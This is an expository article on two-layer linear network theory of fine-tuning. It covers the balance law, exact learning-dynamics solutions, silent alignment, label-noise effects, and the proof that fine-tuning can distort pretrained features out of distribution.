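# Two-layer linear models of how pretrained features change during fine-tuning

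## The two-layer linear model and why it is studied

A two-layer linear model is a neural network that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then multiplies the result by a second set of weights. Researchers use it to study fine-tuning, which means further training a network on a narrower task after it has been trained on a large body of data. The model is far too weak to recognise an image or continue a sentence, but its training equations are short enough to write down and sometimes to solve. They show how each layer affects the way the other changes during training.

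### Backbone, head and features

Pretraining fits a network to a large, general data set, and fine-tuning continues training from those weights. Pretraining can improve accuracy considerably. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which pretraining an image network on ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image task, from 94% to 98%.

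The pretrained network's last layer rarely suits the new task. For example, a layer that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has the wrong outputs for a task with ten. Practitioners therefore keep the layers below it, called the backbone, and attach a new last layer, called the head, whose weights usually start as random numbers or zeros. The backbone turns an input x into a list of numbers, the features z, and the head turns the features into a prediction. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both together.

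In the linear model the backbone is a matrix B with k rows and d columns, the head is a vector v of k numbers, and

f(x) = vᵀBx = vᵀz, with z = Bx.

Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels in a vector Y. The squared loss is L = ½‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and r = Y − XBᵀv is the residual, the part of each label that the model still misses. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that training becomes a pair of differential equations:

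dv/dt = B Xᵀ r

dB/dt = v rᵀ X

Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, use this loss. Kumar and colleagues drop the ½, which only changes the speed of the clock. (They also print the backbone's gradient with its sign reversed. The argument they draw from it depends only on where the gradient is zero, so the slip does no harm.)

Multiplying the second equation by any input x gives the motion of that input's features: dz/dt = (rᵀXx) v. At every instant, all features move along the line on which the current head lies. How far they move depends on the residuals and on the overlap between x and the training inputs. An input orthogonal to every training example has no overlap, so its features never move. Kumar and colleagues' proof that fine-tuning can distort good features starts from this difference between directions inside the span of the training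 examples, called the training span, and directions outside it.

### One loss, many end points

The function f is linear in x, but training is a nonlinear problem because B appears in the equation for v and v appears in the equation for B. The smallest case, with two input coordinates and one feature, shows this. Here v is a single number and B is a row (b₁, b₂). If the only training example is x = (1, 0) with label 1, the prediction is vb₁. The loss is zero at v = b₁ = 1 and at v = b₁ = −1, but it is ½ at their midpoint, v = b₁ = 0. A convex loss cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex. Both gradients also vanish at the midpoint, which is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

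The loss landscape is otherwise benign. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that the loss of a two-layer linear network is convex in each layer when the other is fixed. They also showed that, under mild conditions on the data, the loss has a single minimum up to equivalent rewritings of the weights, and all its other critical points are saddles. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the absence of bad local minima to linear networks of any depth. But there are infinitely many global minima, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) stress in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The difficulty is therefore usually in determining which minimum training reaches, rather than whether it reaches one.

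That matters most when the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more free parameters than the training data determine. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, describe such a system as having many weight settings with zero error, with the training algorithm's bias determining which one is selected. Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input coordinates, 100 features, and training examples that span 5,000 directions as typical sizes. The backbone then has a million entries. Some of the freedom in choosing weights is harmless, because doubling B and halving v doesn't change any predictions. But the data also don't determine how the function responds along the 5,000 input directions outside the training span, where two perfect fits can disagree completely.

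We can train the model in the earlier small example from two starting points. The "pretrained" model starts with B = (2, 1) and v = 0, and the model trained "from scratch" starts with B = (0.1, 0.1) and v = 0.1. Gradient flow takes the pretrained model to v ≈ 0.486 and B ≈ (2.058, 1), and the other to v = 1 and B = (1, 0.1). Both then fit the training example exactly, predicting 1. On the unseen input (0, 1), the fine-tuned model predicts 0.486 and the model trained from scratch predicts 0.1. Training on this example doesn't change the second entry of B, so the fine-tuned model keeps the value learned in pretraining.

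Fine-tuning and training from scratch thus minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights, as Kumar and colleagues point out. An analysis can't distinguish them by examining the loss or its minima, so it has to follow the path that training takes from those starting weights. Most earlier work on two-layer linear networks had followed this path only from random and often very small weights, which represent a pretrained backbone poorly.

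### The balance law

One fact makes the path tractable. Differentiate vvᵀ and BBᵀ, two k-by-k matrices, and substitute the flow equations:

d(vvᵀ)/dt = (dv/dt)vᵀ + v(dv/dt)ᵀ = B Xᵀ r vᵀ + v rᵀ X Bᵀ

d(BBᵀ)/dt = (dB/dt)Bᵀ + B(dB/dt)ᵀ = v rᵀ X Bᵀ + B Xᵀ r vᵀ

d(vvᵀ − BBᵀ)/dt = 0

The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, whatever the data. Summing its diagonal shows that ‖v‖² − ‖B‖² is also constant, where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squares of the backbone's entries. If the head grows, ‖B‖² therefore increases by the same amount as ‖v‖². Because B changes only inside the training span, this growth raises the total squared length of the features over a set of perpendicular unit inputs that fill the span. The law fixes only that total, so one example's features may still shrink while others lengthen.

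In the small example with the pretrained start, b₂ stays at 1 and v² − b₁² stays at −4. Since vb₁ = 1 at the end point, v² = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236 and b₁² ≈ 4.236. The head's square, v², rises from 0 by about 0.236, and b₁² rises from 4 by the same amount.

With many features, the matrix form is more informative than the sum. It implies that BBᵀ after training equals BBᵀ before training, plus the final vvᵀ, minus the initial vvᵀ. If the head starts at zero, BBᵀ therefore changes only along the direction of the final head in feature space.

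Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, used the law to reduce the coupled equations to a solvable one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, traced its scalar form to a symmetry, since multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the other by the same number does not change the loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that the matrix form holds for any differentiable loss and needs only two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, a weaker form holds: for every hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization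 in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses a coordinate-by-coordinate version in explaining which solution fine-tuning selects.

Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. In one step of size η, the terms proportional to η cancel as above, but terms proportional to η² remain, and the balance can drift. For the related problem of factorising a matrix, Du and colleagues proved that the drift stays small if the step size shrinks fast enough. Unequal learning rates change the law. If the head's learning rate is a times the backbone's, the conserved matrix becomes vvᵀ/a − BBᵀ, so when vvᵀ grows by a given amount, BBᵀ grows by only 1/a as much. This fits the advice in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), where a much faster head protects pretrained features that equal rates would alter substantially.

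### Four measures of feature change

Write z₀ for an input's features before fine-tuning and z_T for its features afterwards. Ren and colleagues compare them by four quantities: the distance ‖z_T − z₀‖, the new length ‖z_T‖, the dot product z_Tᵀz₀, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. One number will not do, because features can stretch, turn, or do both. Take z₀ = (3, 4), which has length 5 and a dot product of 25 with itself:

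| Features after fine-tuning | Distance | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8): stretched | 5.0 | 10 | 50 | 1.0 |
| (5, 0): turned | 4.5 | 5 | 15 | 0.6 |
| (10, 0): stretched and turned | 8.1 | 10 | 30 | 0.6 |

The first two rows have nearly the same distance, but one is a stretch and the other is a turn. A head that separated two classes by the direction of their features would still work after the stretch but might fail after the turn. In the last row, the dot product rises from 25 to 30 even though the features now point well away from their original direction, because the dot product also depends on length. The cosine is the only one of these measures that does not.

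The four quantities are not independent. Since ‖z_T − z₀‖² = ‖z_T‖² + ‖z₀‖² − 2z_Tᵀz₀, the original length and any two of distance, new length and dot product determine the rest. A theory that predicts the new length and the dot product therefore predicts all four for that input. Averages over many inputs need more care, because the average cosine generally differs from the cosine computed from the average dot product and average lengths.

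### Lazy and rich training, and the tangent kernel

Training is lazy when the features barely move and rich when they change substantially to suit the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term "lazy" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* for a model that behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They showed that nearly any model trains this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the labels. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce one of the original demonstrations, in which a network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a network of three. With an output factor of 30, the loss falls while the weights barely move, whereas with a factor of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around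 the three directions that the smaller network uses.

The small example shows both regimes. Fine-tuning moved b₁ from 2 to 2.058, about 3%, whereas training from scratch multiplied it by ten. But a pretrained start does not guarantee lazy training. If the label is 10 instead of 1, the balance law implies that the same pretrained b₁ rises from 2 to about 3.49, an increase of about 75%. Whether training is lazy therefore depends on the gap between the labels and the initial predictions, as well as on the size of the initial weights.

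The tangent kernel (NTK, for neural tangent kernel) puts this in terms of gradients. For two inputs x and x′ it is the inner product of the model's gradients with respect to all its weights, and it measures how far a training step on one input shifts the prediction on the other. In the two-layer linear model the gradient is Bx for the head and vxᵀ for the backbone, so

K(x, x′) = zᵀz′ + ‖v‖² xᵀx′.

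The kernel K changes whenever the features or the length of the head change. Holding it at its initial value makes training a linear problem, an approximation that is accurate in the lazy regime but misleading in the rich one. On the training example, K goes from 4 to about 4.47 under fine-tuning, and from 0.02 to 2 when training starts from scratch. If the head starts at zero, the backbone's gradient is zero at the start and stays zero in the approximation, which therefore reduces to linear probing and ends at v = 0.5 and b₁ = 2.

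Ren and colleagues use a different kernel, built from the gradients of the features with respect to the backbone parameters alone. In the linear model, this kernel equals xᵀx′ times the identity matrix, so it stays constant throughout training, even in the rich regime. Mistaking it for the other kernel would lead to the wrong conclusion that the linear model is always lazy.

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs and nonlinear in their weights, with networks whose tangent kernel is frozen, for which the reverse is true. The frozen-kernel networks can represent complicated functions but cannot learn new features, while deep linear networks can learn features but represent only linear functions. They also cite evidence that language models fine-tune in a nearly linearised regime, which would make the frozen kernel a serious alternative to the two-layer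 model in that setting.

### The case for a linear stand-in, and against it

Baldi and Hornik argued in 1989 that linear networks are interesting for their internal representations and how these change during learning. A linear network can compute only linear functions, and they acknowledged that one can always multiply its layers together to get a network with no hidden layer, but doing so removes the internal representations. With a single output, the second layer does not even restrict which linear functions the network can compute, since vᵀB can equal any row of d numbers.

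Saxe and colleagues made this reply quantitative. They conceded that a linear network will do badly on complex real problems, and studied its training instead. The loss of a large nonlinear network often stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The same happens in linear networks. In the flow equations, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer, so when both layers are small, progress is slow until growth in one speeds up growth in the other. In the example from scratch, the prediction rises about nineteen times faster when v and b₁ have reached 0.5 than when they were at 0.1. Saxe and colleagues compared their formulas with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with a 1,000-number target, and found a reasonable match for linear networks and for networks with a smooth nonlinearity (tanh). They warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem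 and should fail once a network's units leave their nearly linear range.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to fine-tuning. Plateaus come from small starting weights, and the pretrained example above starts with b₁ = 2, so its prediction rises at full speed immediately, with no plateau. The coupling between the layers carries over to fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to show whether it is enough to describe a pretrained network.

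Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, argue for a more modest use of the linear model, as a control. If an effect already appears in a linear network, then layered weights are enough to produce it, and an explanation need not begin with the nonlinearity or the details of the data. They apply this argument to several puzzles, including grokking, where a network starts to succeed on new examples only long after it has fitted its training set. However, an effect missing from the linear model may still be common in real networks.

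The model is still used to study how features change, which a frozen kernel cannot represent. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how a single gradient step changes the features of a deep linear network and when the new features predict better than the old ones. The step strengthens the features in a direction aligned with the labels. This improves predictions when the inputs have one sufficiently dominant direction that also matters for the task. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the updated model cannot outperform a well-tuned model with fixed features.

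*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adds nonlinearity back by studying gated linear networks, in which switches turn linear parts on or off for each input. Any ReLU network can be written as a gated linear network by copying its pattern of active units, but this helps explain the network only if a few patterns suffice. One test used four examples that a network could separate either by a simple linear rule or by the exclusive-or rule, which no linear function can compute. The loss curve of a 128-unit ReLU network followed that of the gated network for whichever rule was learned faster, and the switch between rules occurred close to the predicted point. For these small tasks, the linear equations with the right switches described a nonlinear network well. Jarvis and colleagues do not claim that finding the switches is easy in general.

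The objection that the two-layer model is linear is stronger against some of its predictions than others. Du and colleagues proved that the link between the growth of the head and the growth of the weights beneath it also holds in ReLU networks under gradient flow. The objection is much stronger against the prediction that features do not change for inputs orthogonal to the training data. That prediction depends on the backbone's kernel being xᵀx′. In a nonlinear backbone, the kernel depends on the weights, so training on one image can change the features of another even if their raw pixels do not overlap.

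## Exact solutions for how features grow and turn

The flow equations have closed-form solutions for uncorrelated inputs with special starting weights, and for a single training example with any starting weights. No general closed-form solution is known.

### Separate modes with S-shaped curves

Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, which means that XᵀX is the identity matrix and the inputs vary equally in every direction. They allowed several outputs, so the head is a matrix V with one column per output, and the prediction is VᵀBx. The labels enter the equations only through C = YᵀX, which measures how strongly each output varies with each input coordinate. The singular value decomposition splits C into modes, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength σ.

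The solution also needs a tidy start. Each mode has its own direction in feature space, perpendicular to all the others. The backbone sends the mode's input direction there with strength a, and the head passes it on to the mode's output direction with strength b. Modes arranged like this never interfere, and each one obeys

da/dt = b(σ − ab)

db/dt = a(σ − ab)

If a = b at the start, they stay equal. The product u = ab then satisfies du/dt = 2u(σ − u), and from a starting value u₀ it follows

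u(t) = σ exp(2σt) / (exp(2σt) − 1 + σ/u₀).

A mode of strength 2 with u₀ = 0.001 grows along an S-shaped curve, with u equal to 0.05 at time 1, 0.34 at time 1.5, 1.20 at time 2 and 1.83 at time 2.5. It reaches half its final value at time 1.90. A mode of strength 1 with the same start has reached only 4% of its final value by then, and reaches half at time 3.45. Stronger modes are learned first, and the learning time is proportional to 1/σ, apart from a factor that depends logarithmically on the starting value.

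An input of length 1 along the stronger mode has features of length a = √u, which grow from 0.03 to 1.41. The aligned start fixes the direction of these features, so this solution describes only how they grow, not how features turn.

Saxe and colleagues also used it to work out when pretraining speeds up later training. They pretrained a linear network to reproduce its own inputs, which leaves the modes with strengths near 1 instead of near 0. For a mode of strength 2, starting from u₀ = 1 instead of 0.001 cuts the time to reach 90% from 2.45 to 0.55. This speedup requires the input directions that matter for the new task to coincide with the principal components of the inputs, the directions along which they vary most. This held approximately for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A five-layer linear network pretrained this way learned to classify the digits faster than one that started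 from small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining.

### Starts that already hold knowledge

Fukumizu had handled a different class of starting weights in 1998, by following products of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Stack Bᵀ on top of Vᵀ to form one tall matrix W, and let G = WWᵀ. One block of G is BᵀB, which gives the dot product between the features of any two inputs. Another is VᵀB, the function that the network computes. With whitened inputs the flow equations read

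dBᵀ/dt = CᵀVᵀ − BᵀVVᵀ

dVᵀ/dt = CBᵀ − VᵀBBᵀ

and the last term in each is cubic in the weights. Now suppose that the matrix conserved by the balance law is a multiple of the identity, VVᵀ − BBᵀ = λI. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, call such weights λ-balanced. Then VVᵀ equals half of VVᵀ + BBᵀ plus λI/2, and BBᵀ equals the same half minus λI/2. Substituting these turns the two equations into one:

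dG/dt = FG + GF − G²

Here F is a fixed matrix with −λI/2 and λI/2 in its diagonal blocks and Cᵀ and C in the others. This is a matrix Riccati equation, and it has the same form as the equation for u above, growth minus a square. Its solution is

G(t) = exp(tF) W₀ [I + W₀ᵀ (∫₀ᵗ exp(2τF) dτ) W₀]⁻¹ W₀ᵀ exp(tF).

The outer factors amplify the starting weights W₀ along the directions the task favours, and the inverse in the middle stops the growth once the model has learned the task.

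Fukumizu solved the case λ = 0. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, used the equation for networks that have learned one task and go on to another. Zero balance is a natural assumption there. A network that starts from tiny weights has a conserved matrix close to zero, and keeps it through the first task and into the second. All of these solutions assume squared loss and gradient flow, and they differ in the rest:

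| Solution | Inputs | VVᵀ − BBᵀ at the start | Number of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saxe and colleagues | whitened | set by one a and one b per mode | one direction for each learned mode |
| Fukumizu | whitened | zero | at most the number of inputs, which must equal the number of outputs |
| Braun and colleagues | whitened | zero | the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs; the starting function must have full rank |
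| Dominé and colleagues | whitened | λI | the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs |

Dominé and colleagues describe their assumptions as strictly weaker than the earlier ones, but they exclude hidden layers narrower than both the input and the output, which they say Fukumizu allowed.

λ measures the relative scale of the two layers and is positive if the head is larger and negative if the backbone is. Once a mode of strength σ is learned, its squared strength is √(σ² + λ²/4) − λ/2 in the backbone and √(σ² + λ²/4) + λ/2 in the head. The small pretrained example in the previous section had λ = −4 and σ = 1 along its training input, and these formulas give the same values found there, 4.236 for the backbone and 0.236 for the head. If the head starts at zero, the backbone's squared strength starts at −λ. For σ = 1, it rises from 4 to 4.24, from 1 to 1.62, or from 0.01 to 1.005, depending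 on λ. The first case is nearly lazy and the last is fully rich. The learning curve is S-shaped when λ is near 0 and the weights start small, and it approaches a plain exponential with rate |λ| when |λ| is large.

The layer that starts large changes little, so the layer that starts small learns whatever is specific to the task. Dominé and colleagues showed this on a toy task in which living things share properties according to a family tree. They then taught the trained network a new property of one item. The property carried over to related items when λ was zero or positive, because the backbone had learned the tree's structure. When λ was negative, the backbone had started large and barely changed, and the property did not carry over.

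A large backbone can still turn a long way. Take two inputs, (1, 0) with label 0 and (0, 1) with label 1, and a single feature with B = (10, 1) and v = 0. The feature responds ten times as strongly to the input with label 0 as to the other. Within 0.05 time units the head settles near 1/101, the best value for this feature, and the loss drops only from 0.5 to 0.495. The backbone then turns very slowly. The loss reaches 0.25 at about time 230, and B ends close to (0, 10.05), having turned by 84 degrees with almost no change in length. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. It occurs in networks with more inputs than outputs when the backbone is much larger than the head and no head can fit the task using the initial features.

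They also rescaled the layers after pretraining and then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning was faster and gave better final results as λ increased, and gave worse results as λ approached 0. Part of the speedup may simply come from larger weights training faster, since at a fixed learning rate the exponential regime converges at rate |λ|.

Three features of these solutions limit what they can say about fine-tuning:

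- Whitened inputs in this strict sense cover every input direction. With enough features, every start then leads to the same function, and no directions remain outside the training span where fine-tuned models could disagree.
- A new head usually breaks the balance condition. If the head starts at zero, λ-balance requires BBᵀ to be a multiple of the identity, so all features must be equally strong and uncorrelated. A pretrained backbone has no reason to look like that.
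- The solution determines the features only up to a rotation of feature space. It gives their lengths and their angles to each other at any time, but not directly the angle between an input's new features and its old ones.

Dominé and colleagues argue that ordinary random initializations come close to λ-balance in wide networks, because each entry of VVᵀ − BBᵀ approaches the corresponding entry of λI. But the eigenvalues of VVᵀ − BBᵀ need not approach λ, because, as Saxe and colleagues note, the singular values of a random Gaussian matrix stay spread out however large the matrix is.

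### One training example, worked in full

With a single training example, the starting weights can be anything. Let the input x have length 1 and label y, write z for its features, and take the loss ½(vᵀz − y)². The flow equations become

dz/dt = r v, dv/dt = r z, with r = y − vᵀz.

Adding and subtracting them separates the problem. The sum z + v grows at rate r and the difference z − v shrinks at the same rate. If s is the total of r over the whole of training, then z + v ends up multiplied by exp(s) and z − v by exp(−s). Adding the two and halving gives

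z_T = cosh(s) z₀ + sinh(s) v₀.

So the new features are a mixture of the old features and the starting head. They can turn only if the starting head is not parallel to the old features.

It remains to find s. Let P = ‖z₀ + v₀‖² and M = ‖z₀ − v₀‖². The prediction vᵀz is a quarter of ‖z + v‖² − ‖z − v‖², and at the end it equals y, so exp(2s)P − exp(−2s)M = 4y. This is a quadratic equation in exp(2s), with the positive root

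exp(2s) = (2y + √(4y² + PM)) / P.

For z₀ = (1, 0) and y = 1, six starting heads give these results:

| Starting head v₀ | Initial prediction | Squared length of z_T | Dot product with z₀ | Cosine with z₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.618 | 1.272 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.443 | 1.201 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.414 | 1.099 | 0.924 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.295 | 1.120 | 0.984 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
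| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The heads (0, 0) and (0, 1) both predict 0 at the start but lead to different features. With (0, 0), the features only stretch, although a frozen tangent kernel would leave them unchanged. With (0, 1), they stretch less and turn by 22.5 degrees. The last two heads already predict the label, so the features don't change, even though (1, 1) points well away from z₀. The dot product varies less simply than the length. When the head's second coordinate is 0, raising the first from 0 to 0.5 to 1 steadily lowers the dot product. When the second coordinate is 1, the dot product first rises and then falls, because the features turn less while they still grow.

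The length has a rule of its own. The equations above imply that ‖z_T‖² + ‖v_T‖² = √(4y² + PM), and the balance law fixes ‖z_T‖² − ‖v_T‖² at its starting value. Hence

‖z_T‖² = ½ (√(4y² + PM) + ‖z₀‖² − ‖v₀‖²).

Since PM = (‖z₀‖² + ‖v₀‖²)² − 4q₀², where q₀ is the initial prediction, the features end up longer exactly when |y| > |q₀|, and shorter when the head overshoots. For example, with v₀ = (2, 0), the initial prediction is 2 and the features shrink from length 1 to 0.55.

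If the head starts with the wrong sign, at v₀ = (−0.5, 0), the features shrink to length 0.87 while the head passes through zero. They then grow to 1.20, the same final length as from (0.5, 0). The formula fails for v₀ = (−1, 0), because z₀ + v₀ = 0 and so P = 0. From there, the features and head shrink together towards zero, and the loss stalls at the saddle point with the label unlearned. A network with λ = 0 reaches this starting point if it learns the label −1, which leaves v = −z, and the label then flips to +1. Braun and colleagues found the same failure in larger networks, and Dominé and colleagues showed that any nonzero λ avoids it. In simulations with λ = 0, rounding errors let the network escape, but very slowly.

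The features of any other input x′ shift by xᵀx′ times the shift in z.

### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solved a more general version of this problem. They allowed any number of features, different learning rates for the two layers, and any number of training examples whose inputs all lie on one line. With equal learning rates and one example, their solution reduces to the formula for exp(2s) above. Unequal rates change both the speed of training and the solution it reaches.

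They describe feature learning through the angle between the head and the features. In alignment the angle narrows, in disalignment it widens, and in rescaling the two vectors change length. They prove that the angle changes in only one direction during training. The reason is simple when there is one training example. At each instant, training adds a multiple of v to z and a multiple of z to v, which leaves the area of the parallelogram between the two vectors unchanged. The tangent of the angle equals that area divided by the prediction, so the angle narrows as the prediction rises towards a positive label. If v₀ = (0, 1), the angle narrows from 90 degrees to 45. If v₀ = (2, 1), the prediction starts at 2, above the label of 1, so the angle widens from 27 degrees to 45, and the features shrink from length 1 to 0.67.

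The solution also makes the boundary between lazy and rich training precise. In the one-example case, the error eventually decays at the rate √(4y² + PM), where 4y² comes from the label and PM from the starting weights. If PM is much larger than 4y², the starting weights are large enough that small changes to them can fit the label, so the features barely move. For wide networks, Xu and Ziyin used this comparison to derive rules for scaling the starting weights, the learning rates and the output so that training stays in one regime as the width grows.

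They tested those rules on two-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the lazy regime, the relative change in the weights should fall as a power of the width, with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 for three ways of setting the starting weights. The measured exponents were 0.47, 1.08 and 1.93. Moving one of the three methods into the rich regime raised its test accuracy by about 5%.

The evidence for disalignment is weaker. Xu and Ziyin trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from starting weights of different sizes. All runs fitted the training images perfectly, but those with larger starting weights ended with larger weights and lower test accuracy. Xu and Ziyin say that only disalignment can explain this. Yet a network that starts with larger weights could end with larger weights for many reasons, and this experiment did not measure the angles between layers. A separate test measured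 these angles in a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. Neighbouring layers aligned during training, and the alignment disappeared when the starting weights were large.

### Silent alignment

When all the weights start small, features turn long before the loss falls. Suppose z₀ = (0.001, 0), v₀ = (0, 0.001) and y = 1 in the one-example equations. The prediction is close to 0 at first, so r stays close to 1, z + v grows like exp(t) and z − v shrinks like exp(−t). By time 2 the features have turned 44 of the 45 degrees they will ever turn, but the prediction is only about 0.00003. It doesn't reach half the label until time 7.25.

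Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment and worked it out for a two-layer linear network with many examples. Their labels are σβᵀx, where β is a unit vector that marks the input direction that matters for the task. They assume small random weights of scale ε, and whitened inputs in a looser sense than before: the inputs must vary equally in the directions they cover, but need not cover all of them. Training then has two phases:

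1. At times of order 1/σ, the backbone becomes sensitive mainly to β. The tangent kernel becomes proportional to xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′, so it counts overlap along β twice. The loss has hardly moved.
2. At times around (1/σ) log(σ/ε²), the weights grow to full size and the loss falls. The kernel is multiplied by a growing number but keeps its shape.

Smaller starting weights delay the second phase without shifting the first, so the gap between them can be made arbitrarily long. As a result, the trained network computes the function you would get by fitting the data with its final tangent kernel held fixed, even though the kernel changed drastically during training.

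Uneven inputs weaken the effect, because the early phase then turns the backbone towards Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the input covariance matrix. If two uncorrelated input coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and the task weights them equally, the backbone first turns to 14 degrees from the first axis and must then turn to 45 degrees while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed the trend with a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The final kernel reproduced the network's predictions better when the images were closer to whitened. On whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, a similar network finished aligning at about time 50, and its loss began to fall at about time 300.

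In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) extended the analysis to networks whose numbers of inputs, features and outputs all grow in proportion, so many modes are learned at once. They assumed fully whitened inputs, fewer features than inputs, a head that starts at zero, and a backbone that starts as random perpendicular directions of equal length √(2ρ). This initialization is λ-balanced with λ = −2ρ, so the Riccati solution applies, and they used random matrix theory to find its limit as the dimensions grow.

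When ρ is small, the directions again align at times of order 1 while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss falls later, at times proportional to log(1/ρ). By then the alignment error has vanished, and the remaining loss comes entirely from modes not yet learned. At time c·log(1/ρ), the network has learned exactly the modes stronger than 1/(2c). With ρ = 10⁻⁸, for example, a mode of strength 2 appears at about time 4.6 and a mode of strength 0.5 at about 18.4. In a small network the loss falls in steps, one per mode, which merge into a smooth decline when the network is very large.

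If there are more features than modes, the alignment error falls exponentially. If there are fewer, the network can learn only the strongest modes, and it separates those near the cutoff slowly, so the error falls only as 1/t. Simulations with 500 inputs followed both predictions closely. Martin and colleagues suggest that the early alignment should also occur without whitening, since the terms that involve Σ are negligible while the weights are tiny. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the network first aligns with C, which points along Σβ when the inputs are uneven.

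A pretrained backbone does not start with small weights, so fine-tuning has little room for a silent phase, and the features turn while the model learns to predict the label. In the worked example with z₀ = (1, 0) and v₀ = (0, 1), the features have turned 13 of their 22.5 degrees when the prediction reaches half the label.

### Noisy labels and the balance law

All the solutions so far rely on the balance law, which holds exactly only for infinitely small steps. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the law's failure causes the result. Their network has one output, and each training step uses one example, with its label randomly shifted up or down by a fixed amount.

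Consider one feature, with incoming weights w (a row of the backbone) and outgoing weight v_i in the head. One step of size η changes ‖w‖² − v_i² by

η² r² (v_i² ‖x‖² − (wᵀx)²).

Without noise, r goes to zero as the model fits the data, and these small changes stop adding up. Fresh label noise keeps r away from zero, so the drift continues throughout training. Zhang and colleagues start each w with length about 1 and each v_i close to zero. The bracket is then usually negative, and the backbone shrinks.

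They proved that this takes the network out of the lazy regime and that the features then align with the true solution. The proof assumes a very wide network, a small learning rate, a large data set, bounded inputs with high enough dimension and a true solution with a small norm. Their definition of leaving the lazy regime is easy to meet, because with k features each w only has to move by more than 1/√k, which is 0.01 for 10,000 features. The continued shrinking is the more informative part of the result.

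Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a 5% to 20% chance of replacing each label with a wrong one. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5%, and the networks kept more of their accuracy after losing a given share of their weights. In a wide residual network trained on 64 images, the first layer's weights shrank under label noise, as the linear model predicts.

These networks all started from random weights, but the drift formula does not depend on where the weights came from, so a large pretrained backbone under a small new head should shrink in the same way. The noise must be fresh at every step, however, because an overparameterised model can fit labels that are wrong but fixed. Once it does, r is zero and the shrinking stops.

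## The proof that fine-tuning can distort good features

The exact solutions do not cover the case closest to real fine-tuning, in which many training examples cover only part of the input space and the pretrained backbone has no special structure. Kumar and colleagues analyzed this case without solving the flow equations, using two quantities that stay constant during training. They proved that weights which keep both quantities at their starting values cannot predict correctly on every input unless the head starts in a special position. Full fine-tuning from a new head therefore gives wrong predictions outside the training span even if the pretrained features are perfect, while linear probing on the same features gives correct ones.

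### What the theory assumes

The correct output for every input is y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, where B⋆ is an ideal backbone and v⋆ an ideal head. The rule is the same for ID and OOD inputs, so the two differ only in which inputs occur. Write w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ for the d coefficients that the rule applies to an input. The other assumptions are:

- The pretrained backbone B₀ is close to B⋆, and both have orthonormal rows, which means rows of length 1 at right angles to each other. The backbone error ε is the largest difference between the features B₀x and UB⋆x for any input of length 1, where U is the rotation that makes this difference smallest. Rotations don't count as errors because the head can undo them.
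- The training inputs span a subspace S with m dimensions, and m + k is less than d. The inputs perpendicular to every training example form a subspace S⊥, which then has more than k dimensions.
- OOD inputs vary in every direction, so the matrix Σ, the average of xxᵀ over them, is invertible. A weaker condition would do, namely that they reach more than k directions outside S.
- The head starts at zero or at random normal values, and training follows gradient flow on the squared loss.

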